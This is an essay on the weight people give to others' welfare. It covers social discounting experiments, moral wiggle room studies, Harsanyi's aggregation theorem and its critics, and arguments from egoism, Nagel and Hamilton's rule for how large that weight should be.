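Here v is the amount a person would forgo for the person at number N, V is the amount they would forgo at no distance at all, and k is how fast their generosity declines as N increases. The altruism weight, in money, is v divided by 75. If V is $75 and k is 0.05, the participant would forgo about $71 for the first person on the list, $50 for the tenth and $12.50 for the hundredth, so the weights are 0.95, 0.67 and 0.17. The amount falls by about $21 between the first person and the tenth, but by only about $1 between the 91st and the hundredth.

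The curve is a measured version of Edgeworth's schedule of weights. Researchers still use the method, and *Development and Validation of the Social Discounting Task* (2025) presents a short form of it. A person could follow the curve exactly and still give their tenth-closest friend a weight of 0.67 at every price and scale.

Evidence suggests that the weight people put on others' welfare depends on when the money is paid. In the two experiments of *Future altruism*, participants chose between hypothetical money for themselves and for someone else, with both payments either immediate or delayed by the same length of time. Social distance affected their choices less when the payments were delayed. Someone who puts more weight on an acquaintance for next year's money than for today's will make a generous plan and then want to revise it when the date comes.

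People may also overstate their generosity when the money is imaginary. *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* raises the worry that participants want experimenters to think well of them, and hypothetical gifts cost them nothing. This would affect the height of the curve more than its shape, because a person who exaggerates for everyone on the list still ranks a sister above a colleague.

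### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (*Exploiting moral wiggle room*, 2007) tested whether generosity in such experiments reflects concern for how the other person fares. In their basic game, the chooser either takes $6 and leaves the recipient $1, or takes $5 and leaves the recipient $5. The fair option costs the chooser $1 and gives the recipient $4 more, so anyone with a weight above 0.25 will choose it, and most people did.

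In another version, the chooser sees only their own payoffs. The option that pays them $6 may be worse for the recipient or better for both, and they can click a button to find out for free. Suppose the chooser has a constant weight a above 0.25, so they would choose the fair option when fully informed. If clicking reveals a conflict, they can switch to the fair option, which they value 4a − 1 more than the $6 option. If there is no conflict, they take the $6. Looking can help and can't hurt by their own standard, so they should click however likely a conflict is.

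Many people avoid learning how their choices affect others. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments that let people choose whether to find out. About 40 per cent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common as a result. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) had already confirmed the original finding in a double-blind experiment designed to exclude other explanations. *More Moral Wiggle Room*, on Overcoming Bias, describes an experiment that tested the same people with the other person's payoffs visible and with them hidden. Of 63 people, 40 gave those payoffs heavy weight when they could see them, but many of the 40 did not look when the payoffs were hidden and looking was free.

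Dana and colleagues also tested a version with two choosers, described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), in which the recipient gets the low payoff only if both pick the selfish option. Each was much more likely to pick it than a person choosing alone. Yet a chooser's decision affects the outcome only when the other has been selfish, and the recipient then loses the same $4 as before. If the selfish outcome also brings the other chooser an extra dollar, the break-even weight rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. Someone with a weight of 0.3 could therefore choose generously alone and selfishly with a partner without contradiction, but it would be odd if enough people had weights in that narrow range to explain the difference.

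Privacy has a similar effect, lowering the amount people give. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 per cent of their budgets when each point they gave up earned the recipient one point. In two other studies the paper mentions, which used a double-blind procedure to hide the choosers' identities from the experimenters, people gave 9 and 15 per cent.

### Consistency without a constant weight

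The experiments with tokens show that a person can choose consistently without a constant weight, at least between sure amounts of money. The 25 students who always divided the payoffs equally broke no axiom, yet no constant weight on money could have produced their choices, or most of the other students' choices. A defender of constant weights therefore can't rely on the argument that a person without one is bound to contradict themselves, and needs stronger conditions, such as those on risky prospects in Harsanyi's theorem.

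Their test also holds the setting fixed. A student could satisfy the axiom on every budget in both an ordinary session and a double-blind one, yet give 23 per cent in the first and 9 per cent in the second. Each set of choices would look rational on its own, but a different function would fit each. Researchers find the conflict only if they compare the settings, and it is then up to the student to say how the settings differ.

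Some differences in weight are easy to defend. If Ana learns that she gives up more for her sister than for a stranger, she will probably not want to change, because the recipients are different people and she can say why that matters to her. This doesn't show that it ought to matter. She can also defend giving more weight to people who have less than she does by saying that she wants to help whoever is worse off. She might consider other facts about the recipient too. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) discuss how merit and luck affect people's views of who should get what.

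Leaving the button alone is harder to defend. The recipient is the same person in both versions and stands to lose the same $4, so his welfare can't explain why the chooser is fair in one and not the other. The chooser needs another reason, such as not wanting to feel selfish. That could make the choices consistent, since a person may put little weight on others but strongly dislike seeing themselves take money from someone. But then the fair choice in the basic game would overstate their concern for the recipient, and the true a may be below 0.25.

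Edgeworth would have looked for the weight a person uses in a calm moment, and neither version of the game quite measures it. The informed chooser knows the facts, which counts in favour of that choice, but may also give more because somebody is watching. A person who wants to settle on a weight would do better to imagine choosing in private while knowing the payoffs. Ignorance is more excusable outside the laboratory, where finding out who made a shirt, and on what terms, takes much longer than a click.

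## Testing whether the weight has to be constant

Two arguments for a constant weight rely on more than consistency in dividing money. One compares the terms on which a person helps others in separate choices. The other, Harsanyi's, adds conditions on how a person ranks gambles.

### The exchange-rate argument

Suppose that on Monday Ana gives up 10 units of welfare to bring strangers 20, and on Tuesday she refuses to give up 1 to bring strangers 50. If she had refused on Monday and accepted on Tuesday, both she and the strangers she wanted to help would have been better off, she by 9 units and they by 30.

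No single weight fits both decisions. Accepting on Monday makes sense only if a is at least 0.5, and refusing on Tuesday only if a is at most 0.02.

In *Your utility ratio*, the blogger salelder imagines two buttons, one that gives you a small electric shock and another that gives a similar shock to a hundred strangers. Most people would take the shock themselves. The number of strangers at which you would switch buttons is your exchange rate. The blogger suggests working out the rate implied by different parts of your life, which may show where you are less generous than you mean to be. salelder admits to failing this test, and might take the shock to spare a single stranger in a laboratory but would pass it on in a similar situation outside.

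The swap works easily in Ana's case because Tuesday's offer required a smaller sacrifice and did more good. Suppose instead that on Tuesday she could have given up 100 units to bring strangers 1,000. Taking that offer in place of Monday's would have meant giving up 90 more units, so the swap wouldn't make everybody better off. If she could have accepted a tenth of Tuesday's offer, she would have given up the same 10 units as on Monday and brought strangers 100 instead of 20. But some offers are all or nothing, like donating a kidney. Someone who makes small sacrifices on poor terms and refuses a large one on good terms may then have no way to do more good without sacrificing more.

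A similar argument applies to several people acting separately. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies agents in distant parts of the universe who have different goals and cannot communicate, but may have reason to cooperate. It shows that unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, some other outcome would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben both support a hospice and a school. Ana will give up one unit for the hospice to get two for the school, while Ben insists on five. If Ana did a little more for the hospice and Ben a little more for the school, both causes might gain. The same is true of one person who makes Ana's trade-off on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday.

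The shared weights in Treutlein's model come from bargaining theory and depend on what each party stands to gain. Everybody in one bargain uses the same weights, but a different set of options could lead to different weights. Similarly, the exchange-rate argument supports using one rate for all the options a person considers together, but not using that rate on every occasion.

### What the swap takes for granted

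Others would be 30 units better off in total, but Monday's strangers would lose the 20 units they received, and Tuesday's strangers, who may be different people, would gain 50. The swap benefits everyone only if the same people are involved on both days. Otherwise, it appeals only to someone who gives equal weight to the two groups' welfare.

Suppose Monday's recipient is Ana's sister, whose welfare she weights at 0.6, and Tuesday's recipients are strangers, whose welfare she weights at 0.01. With the swap, Ana would gain 9 units, her sister would lose 20 and the strangers would gain 50. By Ana's weights, the swap is worth 9 − 12 + 0.5 = −2.5, so she is right to reject it. The argument therefore can't show that she ought to give her sister and a stranger the same weight. It supports only one constant weight for her sister and another for strangers.

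In Blackorby and colleagues' model, a person with different weights for different groups divides a fixed sum among them. At the best division, the group's weight multiplied by the welfare from its last pound is the same for every group. With weights of 1 for family, 1/2 for friends and 1/3 for strangers, the last pound given to friends adds twice as much welfare as the last pound kept in the family, and the last pound given to strangers adds three times as much. An impartial observer would want to move money towards the strangers, but no transfer would be an improvement by the giver's own standard.

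The benefits must also be comparable. If the 20 units are one child's recovery from a serious illness and the 50 are fifty people's relief from a mild headache, a person may deny that the headaches add up to something more important. And Ana's choices must depend only on her concern for people's welfare, since that is all the altruism weight covers. If she had promised to help on Monday, or the people asking on Tuesday wanted her to lie for them, she could refuse on Tuesday without giving their welfare a lower weight.

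Even when all of this holds, Ana's mistake may have been in her planning rather than her values. Blackorby and colleagues propose that people with limited altruism could set a minimum for their own welfare and do as much good as they can without falling below it. Suppose Ana's minimum is 100 units and she starts the week with 110. On Monday she gives up 10 without knowing about Tuesday's offer, so on Tuesday she has nothing left to spare. If she had known about both offers, she would have waited for the better one. With 111 units she would have accepted both, and with 100 neither. Her willingness to help therefore depends heavily on how well off she is, but if she knew all her options, she would never make a choice that a swap could improve for both her and the others.

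The nearly selfish students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment were in the same position. Their weights varied with the payoffs, but their choices fitted a single function that increased with either person's payoff, so no swap within a budget could have given both people more. Anyone who argues against their choices needs an objection other than waste.

### Harsanyi's theorem with one person in society's place

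In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should rank risky prospects. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) consider it a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethics of the last century, and suspect that most ethicists have neglected it because of the mathematics. The proof does not depend on whose ranking it is, so Ana's overall preferences can replace society's ranking.

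It needs four assumptions:

- Expected utility for each person. How good a gamble is for Ben equals the average of his utilities from its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This follows from four axioms. He can compare any two prospects. If one is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Adding the same chance of something else to two prospects does not change which is better (the independence axiom). And no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
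- Expected utility for Ana's overall preferences, which must satisfy the same axioms.
- The Pareto condition for prospects. If two prospects are equally good for each person, including Ana, she is indifferent between them overall. If one is better for someone and worse for nobody, she prefers it.
- Free combination. Any outcome for Ana can go with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this without stating it until 1992. Later authors proved the theorem without it, but the algebra is harder and the weights are no longer unique.

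The utilities in the proof are the numbers that represent how good gambles are for each person. The pair (10, 16) stands for an outcome that gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben a utility of 16.

**Step 1.** Suppose two prospects give Ana the same expected utility and also give Ben the same expected utility. The prospects are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto condition Ana is indifferent between them overall. Her overall utility is therefore a function F(x, y) of only her own expected utility x and Ben's expected utility y.

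**Step 2: F preserves mixtures.** Suppose a fair coin decides between a prospect worth (x, y) and another worth (x′, y′). Each person's expected utility from the gamble is the average of their expected utilities from the two prospects, so the gamble is worth ((x + x′)/2, (y + y′)/2). Because Ana's overall preferences also follow expected utility, F((x + x′)/2, (y + y′)/2) is the average of F(x, y) and F(x′, y′). The same holds for any other probabilities, with weighted averages.

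**Step 3: the function is a weighted sum.** Set F(0, 0) at zero and compare two gambles on a coin. In one, heads gives (10, 16) and tails gives (0, 0). In the other, heads gives (10, 0) and tails gives (0, 16). Both have the list (5, 8), so Ana must value them equally:

½ × F(10, 16) = ½ × F(10, 0) + ½ × F(0, 16)

A one-in-ten chance of (10, 0), and otherwise (0, 0), has the list (1, 0). So F(10, 0) is ten times F(1, 0). By the same reasoning, F(0, 16) is sixteen times F(0, 1), which gives:

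F(10, 16) = 10 × F(1, 0) + 16 × F(0, 1)

The same steps work for other numbers. Dividing by F(1, 0) gives U = u(self) + a × u(Ben), where a = F(0, 1)/F(1, 0). Each additional person adds one more term. The result also holds in a version of decision theory that differs in several ways from the one economists normally use, as Broome (1990) proved in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*.

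The theorem excludes the preferences that Charness and Rabin estimated for their average participant, who gave a weight of 0.423 to the other player and 0.577 to themselves when ahead, but cared almost only about their own payoff when behind. Suppose the payoffs are utilities and a coin flip gives either both people 10 or both nothing. The average participant values this gamble at 5. If the coin flip instead gives 10 to one of them and nothing to the other, the result is worth 5.77 to the participant if they win and about zero if they lose, for an average of about 2.9. Each person has the same even chance of 10 in both gambles, so the participant's strong preference for the first violates the Pareto condition.

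### Whether the proof is a trick

The philosophical blog post *Harsanyi's trick* objects that each assumption looks harmless but that together they are very demanding. It applies the same proof to holidays. Suppose that the value of a holiday, or of a lottery between holidays, depends only on its distance and duration, each scored from 0 to 1. A lottery's distance and duration are the averages for the holidays in it. If a lottery's value is also the average value of its holidays, then the value of any holiday must be its distance plus its duration, provided that the two are equally desirable at their maximum. Nobody could then value each extra kilometre less than the last, or value extra days more when they are far from home.

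If a lottery over trips has an average distance and duration, and only distance and duration matter, then an even chance of a very long trip or no trip is exactly as good as a medium trip for certain. This is absurd, and the post attributes it to the combination of these assumptions.

Ben's case is different because a gamble can really be as good for him as some sure outcome, whereas the average distance of a lottery is an arithmetical figure that matters to nobody. Harsanyi does not stipulate this equivalence, because he derives Ben's utilities from Ben's ranking of gambles. The claim that Ana should be indifferent when every person's prospects are equally good is a substantive moral one, and plausible. But the post is right that the argument depends almost entirely on this claim, and that someone who thinks of the Pareto condition as a truism about sure outcomes may not notice how much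 stronger it is when applied to gambles.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not determine F(0, 1), so a might be 0.9 or 0.0001. Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only the indifference part of the Pareto condition, so it allowed weights of zero or less. An envious person who subtracts half of Ben's utility from her own satisfies that version. The other part of the condition, which requires preferring what is better for someone and worse for nobody, excludes envy. It also excludes egoism, since an egoist would be indifferent to Ben gaining something at no cost to her. But it allows a weight so small that it would never affect a decision.

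The weights on different people need not be equal. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This would set Ana's a at 1. She could instead apply impartiality only among other people, which would give them all the same weight without determining its size. But this narrower principle is an extra assumption, and a person who loves her sister will not accept it.

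The theorem also applies to only one set of preferences at a time. Brandl points out that a Pareto condition alone lets the weights depend in any way on everybody's preferences. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), Weymark calls Harsanyi's theorems "single-profile" results for this reason. If Ben gave up the violin for golf, Ana could lower her weight on him from 0.5 to 0.1 without violating any of the conditions.

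The theorem therefore supports three of the five kinds of constancy: across stakes, across the number of people helped, and between certain and uncertain benefits. It does not support equal weights for all recipients, and it allows Ana to put a lower weight on people born later, as long as each person's weight is fixed.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are numbers that represent a person's ranking of gambles. Sen argued that Harsanyi's theorem proved something about these numbers but nothing about welfare, and Weymark stated the objection formally. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen regarded the theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how one can write a ranking down. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept his criticism without examining it, while those who used utilitarian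 methods made little effort to answer it.

Suppose that a person's welfare is the number of healthy years they have ahead, and that 16 years for certain are as good for Ben as an even chance of 64 years or none. His utility could then be the square root of his years, since the square root of 16 is 4, which is halfway between 0 and 8, the square roots of 0 and 64. Ana puts a constant weight on this utility. Ben's first 16 years add 4 units to it and the next 48 add another 4, so she gives each of the first 16 years three times as much weight, on average, as each of the next 48. Ana satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, but her weight on Ben's healthy years falls as he gets more of them. Philosophers call this kind of concern for the badly off prioritarianism.

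Even given Sen's objection, Ana cannot favour the badly off as much as she likes. In *General and Personal Good*, Broome explains that the theorem links the value of avoiding risk with the value of avoiding inequality. The square root describes how cautious Ben should be with his own years, and Ana has to use the same curve when she compares his years with other people's. If 32 years for certain were exactly as good for him as the gamble, she would have to give each of his years the same weight.

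A defender of constant weights on welfare could therefore try to show that people should be risk-neutral about their own welfare. Broome calls this principle Bernoulli's hypothesis. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. This seems implausible, because it implies that accepting a fair coin toss that would either double everything good in your life or take it all away would be just as good for you as declining it.

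Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. If the theorem holds and people count equally, the same curve must relate welfare to utility for everyone, so one attitude to risk must be correct for all. Risk neutrality then stands out because it favours neither caution nor boldness. The argument is weak, since moderate caution could also be correct for everyone. Someone with a partial ideal also cannot use it, because they do not accept that people count equally.

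Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that "welfare" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one by using gambles. On her view, the word was like "big" applied to cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. Harsanyi thought that refusing to call his utilities welfare, while still using them to evaluate policies, was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

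The reply succeeds only if no other measure of welfare has a better claim. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe one without gambles, in which we judge whether exchanging one life for another would be as great an improvement as some other exchange. Ben might judge that going from 0 to 32 healthy years is as great an improvement as going from 32 to 64, and still regard 16 certain years as equal to the gamble. One measure would then put the halfway point at 32 years and the other at 16. Many people would say that Ben's caution is separate from how much he values the years, which is Sen's point. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it settled the matter in Harsanyi's favour.

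Even on Greaves's view, anyone who uses Harsanyi's theorem to defend a constant weight should state the weight per unit of gamble-based utility and should not expect it to be constant per year of life.

### One kidney and a coin

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond attacked a different assumption. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ben and Carla, who need it equally. In Segal's *Randomization and Fairness*, each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to either one produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of ½, which also totals 1. By Harsanyi's standard, the three policies are equally good, but most people think the coin is better because it gives both patients a chance.

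Preferring the coin is compatible with the Pareto condition, since the coin is worse for Ben than simply giving him the kidney. But it conflicts with the assumption that overall preferences follow expected utility. However the coin lands, the hospital considers the result exactly as good as giving the kidney to Ben. Preferring the coin therefore violates the principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes in every possible case, which Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) call State Dominance in *Fairness and risk attitudes*. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, risk preferences and independence*, find that fair chances conflict with the independence axiom even when the only gambles available are coin tosses.

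The difficulty also arises when the chooser has a claim of her own. Suppose Ana and a friend both want the last ticket to a concert, which is worth 1 unit to whoever gets it. If Ana keeps the ticket, her overall utility is 1. If she gives it away, her overall utility is *a*, the weight she puts on her friend's welfare. If she tosses a coin, it is the average of the two, (1 + *a*)/2. With a weight below 1 she should keep the ticket, and with a weight of 1 all three options are equally good. No weight makes tossing the coin better than both alternatives, yet tossing a coin with a friend is an ordinary thing to do.

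Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that Diamond described the outcomes too crudely. Carla is worse off if the hospital passes her over than if she loses a fair draw, because unfair treatment is itself a harm to her. If that harm amounts to 0.1 units, giving Ben the kidney without a draw produces 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 units, and tossing the coin produces 1. Tossing the coin is then better, and preferring it doesn't violate expected utility. Similarly, Ana's friend may be less disappointed to lose a toss than to watch Ana keep the ticket.

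Bradley and Stefánsson agree that any account of the case has to describe outcomes carefully, but point out that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them, or whether that can be done without contradiction. If a chooser may add a harm whenever her preferences don't fit the formula, any preferences can be made to fit, so the axioms exclude none. The new outcomes are also hard to reconcile with the assumption that outcomes can be combined freely. "Carla loses a fair draw" can't occur in a prospect in which nobody holds a draw, and it can't be combined with "Ben also loses it" if one of them had to win. Broome's reply is most convincing when there is independent evidence of the harm, such as Carla's resentment at how the hospital treated her.

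Bradley and Stefánsson explore a different solution that also gives up expected utility for individuals. Perhaps a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If it is worth 0.6 to each patient, the coin toss produces 1.2 in total, more than the other policies. They find that the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory can support the coin toss only with rather contrived assumptions, but that a theory in which people care about the chances themselves does better.

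This solution would let Ana toss for the ticket while keeping a constant weight. Suppose that a 50% chance of going to the concert is worth 0.6 to each of them. Tossing then scores 0.6 + 0.6a and keeping the ticket scores 1, so tossing is better if a is above two thirds. She would toss with a close friend but not with a stranger. The weight here applies to how good each person's prospects are before the toss, not to their welfare once the result is known. The position is coherent, but it can't rest on Harsanyi's theorem because it abandons two of his assumptions.

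### Whether a partial person should accept the Pareto condition

The Pareto condition does not require impartiality. A mother who gives her daughter a hundred times the weight of a stranger can accept it, because it applies only when nobody loses. The forum post *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* supports the condition on the ground that someone who wants to help others should focus on what benefits them by their own judgment. A person who rejects a prospect that is better for somebody and worse for nobody must be pursuing some aim other than people's benefit. This reason applies equally to a partial person, provided that her partiality consists only of caring more about how some people's lives go.

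Ana should apply the condition to people's prospects as she estimates them, not to their preferences. A numerical example from Brandl shows why. Suppose a day trip will be a swim if it is sunny and a museum visit if it rains. Ben wants only to swim and Carla wants only the museum. Ben is 90 per cent sure of sun and Carla is 90 per cent sure of rain, so each expects 0.9 units from the trip. Staying at home is worth 0.9 to Ben and 0.8 to Carla. Neither objects to the trip and Carla wants to go, but only because they disagree about the weather. If Ana thinks the chances are even, she expects each of them to get 0.5 from the trip, less than either would get at home, so concern for them gives her no reason to send them.

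The case is harder when somebody is certain to suffer a large loss. Suppose that a check-up would make each of a thousand people lose 1 unit but save one of them, nobody knows whom, from losing 990. The check-up leaves each person 0.01 units worse off on average, so by the Pareto condition Ana should oppose it. But if she cares more about people who are badly off, she would favour the check-up once she learned who would otherwise suffer the loss, whoever it was. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore favour it now. A defender of the condition can reply that she would be imposing the check-up on a thousand people, each of whom had reason to decline it. Neither side obviously shows more concern for the people involved.

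Gratitude also conflicts with the Pareto condition. Suppose Ben is equally likely to have kept Ana's secret or betrayed it. One prospect gives him 10 units if he kept it and nothing if he betrayed it, and the other does the reverse. Ben has an even chance of 10 units in both, and nobody else is affected, so the condition requires Ana to be indifferent between them. But if she gives his welfare a weight of 0.5 when he has kept the secret and 0.1 when he has betrayed it, the first prospect is worth 2.5 to her and the second 0.5. The condition therefore rules out withdrawing concern from people who fail to return it, which many people would think entirely reasonable.

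Finally, a person may care about who does the helping. Suppose Ana can read to her own daughter while Ben reads to his son, or they can exchange children for the evening, and everyone would enjoy either arrangement equally. The lists of utilities are the same, so the condition requires indifference. But Ana's reason for staying with her daughter doesn't depend on the daughter gaining something from being with her mother, though sometimes she does. Few parents would be indifferent between bringing up their child and having someone else do it just as well, even if they were sure that nobody's life, including their own, would go any worse.

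## Choosing the size of the weight

Harsanyi's conditions exclude a weight of zero but allow any positive weight, so a person who accepts them still needs a reason to choose 0.5 over 0.0001. Someone who rejects the conditions may think the weight should be zero.

### Zero

Rational egoism sets the weight at zero. The case for it is mainly defensive, since Sidgwick saw no way to argue a consistent egoist out of it. Hills (2009), in *The Significance of the Dualism of Practical Reason*, considers Sidgwick's dualism an extremely powerful sceptical argument that nobody can show an egoist ought to accept morality. But the dualism leaves egoism and altruism equally secure, so an egoist can't use it to convince Ana that she is irrational to help her neighbours.

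A weight of zero doesn't follow from the claim that rational people do whatever best satisfies their preferences. Schmidtz points out that this claim doesn't imply that people care about their own welfare, let alone only about that. David Hume claimed that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. If being rational means satisfying one's preferences, a person who most wants her neighbours to do well is rational to help them, and only people who already give others' welfare no weight have reason to act on a weight of zero.

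Derek Parfit, who did most to revive Sidgwick's problem, rejected egoism for a simpler reason. He thought that several other aims, such as achieving something or doing good to others, are no less rational than a bias in one's own favour. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, reports that Parfit later said this "hardly deserves the name" of argument. Adams still finds it convincing, more so than Parfit's elaborate arguments about time.

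Those arguments build on a remark of Sidgwick's. An egoist asks why he should give up his own pleasure for someone else's greater pleasure. Ana can likewise ask why she should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in ten years. Egoism requires her to count all the times in her life equally and give other people's pleasure no weight, and it is not obvious why reason should require neutrality between times but not between people. The egoist can answer that Ana herself will enjoy the later pleasure, whereas she will never enjoy Ben's. This is a real difference, so the comparison weakens egoism without refuting it.

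An egoist may also have a selfish reason to give up egoism if, as Schmidtz argues, caring about others gives people more to live for. But he gets this benefit only if he comes to care about other people for their own sake, so he can't keep his weight on their welfare at zero and merely pretend to care.

### One

The best-known argument for a weight of 1 is in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a man is standing on Ana's foot. She resents it as well as disliking it, because she thinks her pain gives him a reason to move. The pain isn't his, so she must think that one person's pain can give other people a reason to act. She must then accept that his pain would give her a reason to move if she were standing on his foot. To deny this, she would have to stop thinking of herself as one person among others who are equally real. Nagel compares such a person to someone who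 doesn't see the present as one time among others, and so can't see why next week's toothache should matter today.

If the reason to relieve a pain depends only on what the pain is like, it is equally strong whoever feels it, and a is 1. But Ana's resentment doesn't support a weight as high as 1. She resents the man because he is ignoring her pain. If moving would hurt him almost as much as his staying hurts her, she might well forgive him for staying, which fits a weight somewhat below 1.

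Seeing oneself as one person among others is also compatible with the principle that everybody has a stronger reason to relieve their own pain than other people's. That principle favours nobody in particular, because it applies to Ben as much as to Ana. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2004) accepts that everyone has some reason to relieve a person's pain, and that the person who feels it has a further reason of their own. Nagel later accepted reasons of this second kind.

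Some philosophers still defend the stronger conclusion that reason requires a weight of 1. Paytas (2015), in *Bound to Aim at Good Generally*, gives a Sidgwick-style argument for this view, called rational impartialism. A common complaint is that it asks too much of people. According to salelder, a perfect utilitarian with a job in a rich country would live in a van and donate most of their income. Such demands give people a motive to reject the weight, but they aren't evidence that a stranger's pain matters less than one's own.

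### Genetic relatedness

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a rule for when natural selection favours a cooperative behaviour. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) states the condition as br > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. A person who puts weight a on the recipient's welfare, and so helps whenever a × b > c, follows this rule exactly if a = r. The weight is then 0.5 for a full sister, 0.25 for a niece, 0.125 for a first cousin and about zero for a stranger.

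The costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule are changes in fitness (roughly, the number of offspring), not welfare. Relieving a seventy-year-old sister's arthritis may not give her any more descendants, in which case the benefit b is zero however much her life improves.

Even in biology, the weight is not always constant. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows that the familiar rule holds when effects on fitness are linear and independent, meaning that each act of help adds the same amount whatever anyone else does. If two sisters who help each other achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone, a more complicated rule applies.

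The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull ask what happens when people inherit a general disposition, such as an altruism weight, instead of particular acts. In *A generalization of Hamilton's rules* (2012), they find that selection can then produce more or less cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts. Alger's *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023) explains why with an example like the following.

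Two people fish in the same lake. If one makes an effort of x and the other an effort of y, the first has a fitness of:

(10 − y/2) × x − x²

The more the other person fishes, the less each further hour brings in. If both care only about their own fitness, each makes an effort of 4 and gets 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, with an altruism weight of −0.5, she makes an effort of 4.52. The other person knows what she is like and cuts back to 3.87, because her extra fishing makes his own less productive. She gets 16.02 and he gets 14.98. While spiteful people are rare, they therefore do slightly better than the others and their numbers grow. When two spiteful people meet, each gets only 14.8.

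In games of this form, selection leads to a weight of k/(2 − k), where k measures how much one person's effort raises or lowers the return on the other's. At the lake, k is −0.5 and the weight is −0.2. If two people's efforts help each other and k is 0.5, the weight is about 0.33. Both results require people to know each other's preferences. If they don't, and they meet at random, selection favors those who care only about their own fitness, and the weight is zero.

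People who deal with relatives are more likely than average to meet others who have inherited the same disposition. Alger and Weibull showed in 2013 that selection then favours people who partly consider what would happen if the other person did the same as they do. If the chance that a rare type meets its own kind is s, these people put a weight of s on that imagined result and 1 − s on the actual one. Suppose one of them can lose c to bring someone else b. If both people did this, each would end up with b − c. The person therefore helps if (1 − s) × (−c) + s × (b − c) is above zero, which simplifies to s × b > c. An altruist who puts a weight of s on the other person's welfare would make the same choice.

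Alger and Weibull thought that the two types differ sharply in other situations, and their results suggest that the altruist would then lose. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) dispute this in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*. They show that a type could meet the definition of stability even when the model did not determine how that type would behave, and they try two ways of fixing the definition. With one, the types behave differently but the altruists win. With the other, the moral type can't lose, but anything it does in equilibrium is also an equilibrium for altruists.

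Even if biologists agreed on a number, it would describe what helped genes to spread, and people have no general duty to spread their genes. Schmidtz likewise holds that explaining concern for others in psychological or sociological terms doesn't justify it. A selfish-looking origin also doesn't make the concern itself selfish. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, conclude that humans can be genuinely altruistic, and that this capacity evolved because people mostly directed it at those who contributed to their own fitness, such as children, partners and long-term friends who returned favours. It is not a mistake to direct that altruism at strangers now.

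The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to argue against egoism instead. Natural selection would have led people to feel that their own good is specially important whether or not it is, so the feeling is poor evidence that it is. But selection would also have led parents to feel that their children's good is important. If an evolved origin discredits a belief, it discredits much of benevolence too, though perhaps not concern for distant strangers, which selection is unlikely to have favoured.

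### Asking how many strangers

A person could instead look for the weight by considering particular cases and deciding which choices they would stand by. salelder's test offers two buttons, one that shocks you and one that shocks a group of strangers. Everyone gets a similar shock, so the test avoids much of the difficulty of comparing different people's gains and losses. salelder thinks the highest acceptable exchange rate is about 5, which means a weight of at least 0.2. On this view, taking a benefit that would be worth five times as much to someone else would cause "a little" guilt, and a higher ratio would create an obligation to change.

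salelder admits to going out on a limb, and supports the figure mainly by saying that it roughly matches what people casually do. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) suggests that realistic weights could be quite small, and people who guess at their own exchange rate sometimes put it in the tens or the thousands. A rate of 5 is a minimum standard for decent behaviour, so someone could accept it and still not know whether to use 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

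The test also measures reluctance to cause harm, not only concern for welfare. Pressing the second button means giving strangers a shock, and many people who would not pay a pound to spare a stranger pain would refuse to cause it. Schmidtz's man who never violates anyone's rights but doesn't care how their lives go might take the shock himself rather than shock a single stranger. The test would give him a weight of at least 1, although his real weight is close to zero. In a better test, somebody else would be about to shock the strangers, and you would say how many of them you would have to spare before you would take a shock yourself.

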